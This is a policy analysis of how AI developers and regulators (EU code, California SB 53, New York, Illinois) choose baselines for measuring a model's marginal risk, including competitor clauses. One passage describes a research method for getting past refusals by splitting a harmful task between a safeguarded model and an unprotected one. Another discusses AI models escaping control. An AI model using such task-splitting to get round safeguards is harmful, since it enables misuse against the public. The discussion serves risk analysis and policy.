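The exemption is less precise than the reasoning behind it, for two reasons. First, the code does not specify whether "inferior" means inferior overall or in every capability that matters, and a model can be worse than a downloadable one at most things but better at virology. Second, exempt models are also excused from measures in Commitment 6 that address risks other than theft, such as checking training data for signs of tampering and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out of the company's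 systems. A better free model makes stolen weights less valuable, but it does not make a sabotaged model safer.

The exemption does not cover user-facing safeguards, such as refusals and filters, which fall under Commitment 5. So, unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, it does not justify lowering these safeguards because of what a rival has released.

### Borrowing an older model's assessment

Appendix 2 of the code reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as an already accepted model, called the safe reference model. Suppose a developer already sells a model, Alpha, in Europe and wants to release a cheaper variant, Beta. The developer hopes to treat Beta as "similarly safe or safer" on biological weapons.

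Alpha has to qualify as the reference, which it does if

- it was on the market before the code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report,
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares Beta with Alpha. It must not foresee any materially different way in which Beta could contribute to a biological attack. Beta must score no higher than Alpha on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as access to new tools or weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If it is uncertain about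 the scores or about Alpha itself, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

If Beta passes, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for this risk before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. If Beta passes for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The developer does not have to publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe model, but the code does not make clear whether passing on one risk is enough to qualify for this exemption. The AI Office still receives the report, which must justify the choice of Alpha and the claim that Beta is no more dangerous.

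A safe reference model must itself have acceptable risks, unlike the rival's model in a competitor clause. The code assumes that a developer knows enough to use its own models as safe reference models, along with any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A competitor's closed model would almost never meet that standard. An open-weight model might, if its developer also shared enough about how it was built and tested.

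The weakest reference models are probably the older ones. A model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the code, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These models form a kind of fixed baseline, since no later release can join the group.

### Could small increases accumulate?

The allowance for "minor increases" looks like the tolerance that produces risk creep. Suppose Alpha scores 50% on a test of repairing failed laboratory procedures, Beta scores 52%, and four more models each gain two points, so that the last one scores 60%. If a two-point gain adds no material risk but a ten-point gain does, every model after Alpha passes when compared with the one just before it, even though the last model fails when compared with Alpha.

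Such a chain is possible only if Beta, which qualified by comparison with Alpha, can itself serve as a reference. The code does not address this directly. Beta is too recent to qualify by age, so it must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that Beta did complete it, with the reductions that the code allows. But another passage in Appendix 2 suggests it did not. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months either to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" process for the model that relied on it. This wording implies that a model like Beta has not completed the full process and so cannot serve as a reference. Every comparison would then have to be with Alpha or another fully assessed model. That seems the better reading, but the AI Office could settle the matter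 with one sentence of guidance.

Even if chains were possible, the risk tiers would limit them. Every model still has to pass its developer's test under Measure 4.1, so a model that reached a new tier could not go ahead merely because it resembled its predecessor. If the company defined that tier by a fixed level of ability, a series of small improvements would eventually reach it. Until then, increasingly capable models could go without independent evaluation for that risk. If the company defined the tier relative to current tools, the tier could shift as the models improved and would offer much less protection.

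Benchmarks can also hide differences in capability. If Alpha and Beta both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be nearly equal even if Beta is far more capable. The developer must use benchmarks that are at least state of the art and consider other known differences between the models, which should reveal the obvious cases.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Providers have had to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.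 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The AI Office's power to request information matters most for baselines. The office can ask a company what it compared its model with, even though no measure in the code requires the company to volunteer this. If the answer undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the office can demand further measures.

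Enforcement will probably begin with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The public may therefore not see any pressure on companies to clarify their baselines. The AI Office's capacity is also in doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

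### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025). The main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

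These duties apply whatever baseline a developer uses. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A threshold therefore satisfies the law whether it refers to "currently available tools" or to the tools of 2021. A company that switched from one to the other would probably have to publish a justification, since the change looks material, but it would not have to publish one when its baseline shifts only because the available tools have changed.

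The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company's claim that its model adds little risk could arguably be misleading if the company conceals that it used a very permissive baseline. But the prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that followed one of the accepted definitions of marginal risk would have a good defence.

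The duty to comply with one's own framework may discourage companies from defining baselines precisely, because outsiders can check a precise promise and the state can enforce it. For example, a company commits itself to much more by writing "compared with the best AI models of 2023" than by writing "compared with existing tools."

### The baseline inside the definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 does contain one comparison that every developer must use, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,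 or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that the model outputs if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Legislators added this exclusion late, as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

Under the law, a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer therefore cannot invoke the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot or a downloadable model gives the same answer. It has to find the information in another kind of source, such as a book or website. This resembles a pre-AI baseline, but it has no fixed date, so it changes as the internet grows. It may even include AI output indirectly, because a public website where someone has posted a chatbot's answer is arguably a source other than a foundation model. Specialised AI tools,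 such as one that only designs proteins, might also count as other sources because they are not general-purpose.

The following examples are invented.

| What the model does | Where else people can get it | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a published description of a pathogen | A journal's website | Yes |
| Gives a recipe that only a downloadable model also gives | Another foundation model | No |
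| Combines facts from forty papers into one procedure | The facts are public, the procedure is not | Unclear |
| Works out why a user's own experiment failed | Nowhere | No |
| Attacks a power company's network by itself, using public hacking tools | The tools are public | No, because this is an action |

The third case matters because much of a model's usefulness to a novice may come from selecting and ordering public information. A court would have to decide whether forty scattered papers contain the procedure "in a substantially similar form", and a developer that reads that phrase broadly could leave a lot out of its risk assessments.

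The law provides no baseline for models that act autonomously or evade control. A developer that assesses whether its model could carry out a cyberattack may compare it with human hackers, older software, rivals' models or nothing. The text does not make clear whether "materially contribute" requires a but-for test like the one in Meta's framework, since people ordinarily say that someone contributed to a harm even if another person was ready to do the same.

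*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. That decision could include a requirement to specify the baseline, if the state considered a threshold incomplete without one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments align it with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, with the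 same exclusion for public information.

New York's law differs from California's in two small but relevant ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds, while California's law only requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency, so it could presumably require developers to state their baselines without a new law.

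Under another clause, nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. A company facing a penalty could use this to argue that the attacker had other models to choose from, but the clause does not require a court to accept that argument.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third state law on the same template. The Act again has the same exclusion for public information. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later.

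Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions. The developer's summaries of risk assessments must also be machine-readable, to make its claims about models easier to verify.

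The audit gives a stated baseline more force. If a framework commits the company to a comparison with the tools of 2021, the auditor can check whether staff made that comparison, whereas a framework with no stated baseline gives the auditor no comparison to check. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, so a company can pass with a vague framework or with a permissive baseline that it applies faithfully.

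| Instrument | What it requires on baselines | Comparison built into the rules | Who can see more than the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Justification of how the company decides that risk is acceptable | Stronger downloadable model (for security); safe reference model (for lighter duties) | AI Office |
| California | Description of thresholds | Public information, not counting foundation models | Office of Emergency Services, for risks from internal use |
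| New York, from 2027 | Detailed description of thresholds; the state may add requirements | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services, for risks from internal use |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | Description of thresholds | Same as California | Independent auditors |

US state fines are low by European standards. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

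### Federal guidance and the threat of override

The federal government has addressed marginal risk only in voluntary guidance. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, issued a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models. The draft encourages developers to consider how much a model adds to the risk that already exists. The state laws give such guidance some indirect effect, because a developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If NIST recommended a particular baseline, large developers would have to explain publicly what they had done about it, though they could still choose another.

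The state laws may not last. According to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), President Trump promised a national framework in a December 2025 executive order, and the White House published it in March 2026. The framework calls for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state AI rules. Two earlier attempts in Congress to override them had failed. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) still lists a legal challenge or federal override as possible, but also suggests that the three similar laws could become a national standard in practice.

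*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares state and international rules up to June 2026 and finds that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Congress might well model a federal law on the state bills that passed. Because industry practice on baselines is inconsistent, a federal law based on these would let companies keep choosing their own baselines. If it also overrode state laws, New York would lose its power to require more.

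## The case for letting the baseline move with other models

Developers who let their baseline move with rivals' models usually rely on a substitution argument. A safeguard is worth having because it makes some harm less likely. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, people who can't get dangerous help from one company will use that model instead, so the company's safeguard prevents very little. This is probably correct for some attackers, but the existence of a careless rival is far from enough to establish it.

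### The argument as its holders make it

The Frontier Model Forum does not endorse either kind of baseline, but its objections to fixed ones come close to an industry case for moving ones. Threats change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard that a company set in 2023 and never adjusted would not reflect those changes. A developer that kept to such a standard could fall behind competitors that went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also doubts that developers could sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules on risk.

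OpenAI makes the substitution argument in its framework. It says that if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, severe harm could become much more likely, and OpenAI's own protections could do less to prevent it. Anthropic justified its old competitor clause in a similar way, saying that if a rival had already created a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. Its current policy relies more on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

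These reasons combine into an argument with four premises:

1. The risk that the world faces keeps changing, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
2. A rival has released a model that is as capable as the developer's own and has weaker safeguards.
3. People who want to cause harm can use the rival's model, so the developer's stricter safeguards prevent little harm.
4. Strict safeguards are costly, and a careful developer that loses ground can do less to make AI safe.

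If all four are true, a developer that sticks to an old baseline gives up a lot to protect almost nobody. Biosecurity research offers a partial precedent. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen introduces a new risk. Unlike AI developers, though, those laboratories operate under strict regulation. The same reasoning sounds absurd in aviation, where Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

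Williams and colleagues say a developer must establish three things before it can rely on a rival's model: that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has weaker safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. They found that companies' frameworks do not explain how to establish any of these.

### A world that changes anyway

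The claim that threats change is the least controversial of the four, but it does not show that the baseline should include other developers' new models. Cheaper laboratory equipment makes some attacks easier, and better screening of DNA orders makes them harder. A baseline frozen in 2023 misses both changes. An analyst could account for them by updating everything except the AI models, then comparing today's world with the new model to today's world with only the AI of 2023. A rival could not shift this baseline by releasing a dangerous model.

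The Forum's point about evolving threats is a reason for a developer to update the background against which it measures risk, but the developer needs the substitution argument to justify including rivals' models in that background.

### Knowing what the rival has released

Developers find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic said such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic had full access to its own model, whereas someone assessing a rival's closed model may have only public documents, which can be incomplete, rely on different tests or overstate what the model can do.

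A company should also handle uncertainty about its own model differently from uncertainty about a rival's. When it is unsure about its own model, the cautious assumption is that the model is dangerous, which is how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4. When it is unsure about a rival's model, the cautious assumption is that the model is *not* dangerous, because concluding otherwise gives the company a reason to relax. Accepting weak evidence of danger is therefore careful when a company judges its own model, but reckless when it judges a rival's.

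Comparing safeguards is probably harder than comparing capabilities. Companies keep some safeguards secret for competitive or security reasons, and outsiders can't see all of them by testing a model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. Hidden safeguards make a rival look less careful than it is, so the typical error favours a company that wants to lower its standards. Competitive pressure may encourage the same error.

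Two companies could therefore set off a decline even if neither had done anything wrong. Each sees only part of what the other does, wrongly concludes that the other is less careful, and relaxes its own precautions. Each then has real evidence for a belief that was mistaken at first.

There is little doubt about how well protected a downloadable model is, because anyone can test it and strip out its safeguards. Companies can also let each other run tests, and Williams and colleagues say an evaluation exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic could support these comparisons. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done is a sensible response to the problem, if the company follows it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in relative to its competitors, and will have to use its best judgement.

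### Whether attackers would switch

Even if a developer has established that a rival's model is equally capable and has no safeguards, lowering its own safeguards could still raise the risk of misuse. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

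A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether people know about a rival's model and switch to it. A thousand people want an AI model's help with an attack. The developer's safeguards stop 95% of the people who rely on its model, and it is considering weakening them to stop only 50%. The rival's model stops nobody.

| People who would turn to the rival's model | Get help while the developer's safeguards are strong | Get help after the developer weakens them |
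|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 905 | 950 |
| 400 | 430 | 700 |

In general, if *s* is the share of attackers who would switch, and the developer's safeguards stop a share *b* before the change and *b′* after it, then

increase in the share of attackers who get help = (1 − *s*) × (*b* − *b′*)

The increase is zero only if every attacker would switch or the safeguards stay as effective as before. The substitution argument assumes that *s* is 1. If *s* is 0.9, the argument is roughly right, and a developer might reasonably call the increase small. If *s* is 0.4, weakening the safeguards gives 270 more people the help they wanted.

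Nobody has published a good estimate of *s* for biological or chemical attacks, and it surely differs between attackers. A well-funded group that has planned for months will look for the best model available and learn how to run it. A person with little training may only try the chatbot they already use. Williams and colleagues point out that information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so an attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. Switching from a closed model to an open one can also require computing equipment and some skill. The substitution argument is therefore weakest for novices, the group that OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is concerned with.

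Switching may well get easier as downloadable models become more convenient to run. OpenAI's clause also requires it to acknowledge the change publicly before it lowers its safeguards, and everyone, including attackers, could learn from that acknowledgement that a rival's model is highly capable and poorly protected. OpenAI would then be helping to create the awareness that its argument depends on.

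Even a small increase in risk can matter when the harm is large. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If weaker safeguards raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point, expected deaths would rise by ten a year. OpenAI would have to decide whether that is a "meaningful" increase in risk, and its framework does not define the word.

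### What attackers gain from combining models

The third condition is that an attacker with access to one unprotected model gets no further benefit from a second. Williams and colleagues base their doubts on an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. The researchers paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. They split the task, giving the strong model the difficult but innocent-looking parts and the weak model the easy but plainly malicious ones.

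The tasks were writing code with security flaws, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts and composing manipulative tweets. For some, a person decided how to divide the work between the weak and strong models. For others, the weak model wrote harmless-looking questions for the strong model, then used the answers to complete the original task. In these tests, the two models together succeeded much more often than either did alone, although the strong model never produced anything that looked malicious.

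These tasks are far from building a biological weapon, and the experiment did not test what happens when a developer lowers its safeguards. It also paired a strong model with a weak one, whereas a competitor clause applies when two models are about equally capable. If the rival's model were as good as the developer's at every part of the task, an attacker would have no reason to use both.

Two models can be equally good overall and still have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two stages that must both succeed. The rival's unprotected model gives an attacker an 80% chance at the first stage and 30% at the second. The developer's model gives 30% at the first and 80% at the second. Either model alone gives the attacker a 24% chance of completing both stages (0.8 × 0.3). An attacker who can use both, each for the stage it does best, has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8). A developer that compared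 only overall scores would conclude that its model adds no risk, even though access to it more than doubles the attacker's chance of success.

The experiment also complicates the case for keeping safeguards strict. If the attacker can phrase the second stage as an innocent question, the developer's model will answer it even with its refusals in place. Refusals then provide less protection than the developer thinks, and relaxing them sacrifices less safety. Safeguards that look for suspicious patterns across many requests have a better chance of catching such an attacker, so the result is a reason to be particularly careful about weakening those.

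### Accidents and loss of control

The substitution argument assumes that a person seeking help with something harmful will go elsewhere if refused. This doesn't apply when a model causes harm by accident, because the user wasn't seeking harm. Someone in a mental health crisis who talks to a chatbot, for example, isn't looking for one that will make things worse. If a company weakens the protections for people in that situation, it puts its users in more danger, regardless of what a rival has done to its own. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidents such as bad health advice to increase with the number of people exposed to poorly protected models.

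Loss of control follows similar arithmetic. Suppose one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second company's model has the same chance, independently of the first. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%

With ten such models, the risk would be about 9.6%. The second company's model almost doubles the risk, so the company cannot claim that its model adds nothing on the grounds that the first one is already dangerous.

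The combined chance assumes that the models fail independently. If companies train their models in similar ways, the same flaw might affect all of them, and the combined chance would be lower. In the extreme case where both models always fail together, it would stay at 1%. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make two escapes more than twice as bad as one. Nobody knows whether this added harm would outweigh the lower combined chance.

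The objection about ordinary accidents mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI's competitor clause, because the clause covers only severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The objection about loss of control does apply. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users when it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" in a whole area of capability, without distinguishing between the two kinds. A rival's carelessness might justify relaxing some safeguards against malicious users, but not the ones that keep OpenAI's own models under control.

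### The cost of holding back alone

Safeguards take computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and a rival without such monitoring could use the difference for training or to lower prices. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

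Both examples also show a leading developer accepting these costs. Safety can bring commercial benefits too. Williams and colleagues suggest that a good safety record may attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect its reputation if something goes wrong. This suggests that a developer can be more careful than its rivals for some time, though it doesn't prove that the developer could afford strict safeguards indefinitely.

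Unlike the substitution argument, in which weaker safeguards do little harm, the competitive argument accepts that they may do real harm. Its claim is that the developer makes up for this harm by staying at the frontier, where it can do safety research and influence policy. Testing this claim would require comparing the risk added by weaker safeguards with the risk removed by the developer's continued presence. The risk removed is extremely hard to estimate, and the people most likely to estimate it work for the developer. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

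GovAI agrees that the problem is real and adds that rigid rules can discourage a company from declaring that a model has crossed a high threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, that declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A competitor clause weakens this incentive, but it gives a company that wants to use the clause a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and explained why, which GovAI preferred to keeping a promise that the company might escape through the clause. This argument supports honesty about what a company will do, but it doesn't show whether the lower standard is safe enough.

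### Sudden and gradual erosion

Suppose companies could assess each other perfectly. Williams and colleagues think that safety standards could still erode in two ways.

When every company measures marginal risk against its competitors' models, the least responsible company sets the standard, and safeguards can weaken suddenly. Imagine four companies whose safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a fifth that releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. The first of the four to relax its safeguards would find that fairly hard to justify, since many attackers may never have heard of the fifth company. The last could justify it easily, because attackers could by then choose among several famous, poorly protected models. Most of those models would be poorly protected only because their developers had accepted the argument that attackers could use another model instead.

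Williams and colleagues compare this to a legal problem in asbestos cases. A worker spends a career at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four. If courts accepted this defence, nobody would be held responsible for a death that all five helped to cause. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk and then weakened their protections against it.

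The other way is gradual. Several companies each relax their safeguards a little, each correctly judges that its own change is small, and the total risk keeps growing. This is the risk creep from the earlier five-model example, but weaker safeguards cause it instead of greater capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone.

OpenAI wrote the conditions in its clause partly to avoid a "race to the bottom". The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer rules out the worst kind of race, in which companies keep undercutting each other, but it would still allow a large drop in protection. In the example with five companies, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% of dangerous requests to stopping 25% and still be more protective than the company that stopped 20%.

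Protection depends mostly on the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully. The condition would be strong if OpenAI applied it strictly, because OpenAI would have to consider the attackers who would not switch, the gains from combining models and how loss-of-control risks add up. It would then rarely find that a large reduction in safeguards was safe. The condition is weaker against gradual erosion, because OpenAI does not say whether it would add up the effects of successive adjustments or of similar changes at other companies. If it judged each change separately, many small ones could pass. It could close this gap by counting every change since a certain date, but it would then be using a fixed baseline.

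Public acknowledgement should discourage weak excuses, since outside experts could challenge them. But it might also encourage other companies to lower their standards by showing them that a leading developer has done so. GovAI similarly feared that others would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting duties.

When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. The comparison shows how far a rival's conduct could in principle move the limit, though it is inexact because the new framework dropped the "medium" level and tied its levels to capability. Fortune also reported that AI safety and security experts were split over the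 changes.

As another possible remedy, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to do the same. This commitment would raise standards over time if the baseline is set by the most careful developer, but it would permit the sudden collapse that Williams and colleagues describe if the baseline is set by the least careful.

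A baseline that moves with other models can rise, and two of Anthropic's current commitments are designed to raise its standards in this way. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. If all competitors that have, or will soon have, models that can automate AI research can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own models until it can. The second commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make such arguments, so it is most likely to apply when the race is least dangerous.

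### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly used its competitor clause. Anthropic had a broad one from October 2024 until February 2026, and GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards when it replaced the policy. The new policy did weaken Anthropic's commitments for future models, which the company justified by pointing to what its competitors might do. The reasoning behind the clause therefore had its effect through the policy rewrite.

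OpenAI's announcements since the summer of 2026 point towards stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's use of isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

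The lack of announced adjustments is weak evidence that rivals' models have had no influence. Those models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary safeguard reviews, Google DeepMind's security levels and Microsoft's capability judgements, and the companies have no known duty to announce the resulting adjustments. Because a competitor clause is the most visible way for a rival's model to affect a developer's decisions, it may be the one developers use least.

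## The case for requiring disclosure and leaving the choice to developers

A rival's model can change how a developer judges its own model, or which safeguards it accepts, without anyone outside the company finding out. A disclosure rule would require developers to reveal such comparisons but let them choose which to use. A company could still compare its model with the tools available in 2021, its own last release or the most dangerous model on the market, as long as it described the comparison in enough detail for others to check.

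This approach suits a field in which nobody agrees on the right baseline. It mostly requires information that developers already have, since a company can't conclude that its model adds little risk without comparing it with something. A regulator that later wanted to set a common baseline would also know which ones companies had used and how much the choice had mattered. But disclosure lowers risk only if somebody reads it and can make the developer respond.

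### What the proposals ask for

The call for clarity goes back at least to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which notes that a developer can leave unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems and, if it does, whether that means the company's own models or only its competitors'. A company might even count models it expects competitors to release, in which case each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

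In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A regulator could fairly easily make stating the baseline a legal duty, but that would go beyond these recommendations, which are addressed to developers. Readers would also learn little from the label alone, because "post-AI" could mean a comparison with last week's models or with those of two years ago. Even a company that stated its baseline perfectly might have no plan for reducing total risk.

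*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that signatories of the EU code of practice have discretion over how to justify the risks they accept. The paper proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers make judgements that better science cannot settle. Developers would place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it, but would remain free to decide as they liked. The office could then see which positions are common and which companies are consistent outliers.

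One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision, when testing Astra's abilities, to count a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task if it had been willing. This makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability and more likely to overstate one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but points out that OpenAI's report does not distinguish it from a technical matter. The other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to one of its models.

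Choosing a baseline is a similar judgement, because no experiment can show whether a developer *should* count the harm that rivals have already made possible. The AI Office could therefore include baselines in such a taxonomy, although Martino Lena's examples do not concern them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in their Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose evidence about risk, which government bodies then verify. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, ensure that the government is told enough about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of AI that automates AI research. The law's reliance on disclosed evidence supports requiring companies to disclose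 their baselines, since a figure for added risk is poor evidence without one. But California would have to draw that conclusion itself when it decides how detailed safety frameworks must be.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

If a report gives the baseline's date and lists its tools, readers can reconstruct the comparison. Without these details, even the developer's own staff may disagree about what they compared. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of whether a model helps people with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare it with internet searches, "either implicitly or explicitly". Developers may leave the baseline implicit because nobody thought of it as a choice.

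The list should also include what safeguards the baseline models had during the comparison. Suppose novices get 62% of the steps in a dangerous task right using a downloadable model with its refusals removed, but only 35% with the refusals in place. A new model that brings them to 65% adds 3 percentage points over the first baseline and 30 over the second, although both reports would name the same baseline model.

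Developers should also say which decision the comparison supports, because they may use one baseline to judge capability and another to choose safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate standard for reporting the details of the experiment and how the results inform decisions.

Two more disclosures would make it harder to mislead readers with accurate figures. One is the result under an alternative baseline, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. The other is any change in the baseline since the last report, including changes caused only by the release of new models.

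The following specimen is illustrative. The company (Northlake), its models and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 3 gives people with basic laboratory training little extra help in planning how to produce a known pathogen |
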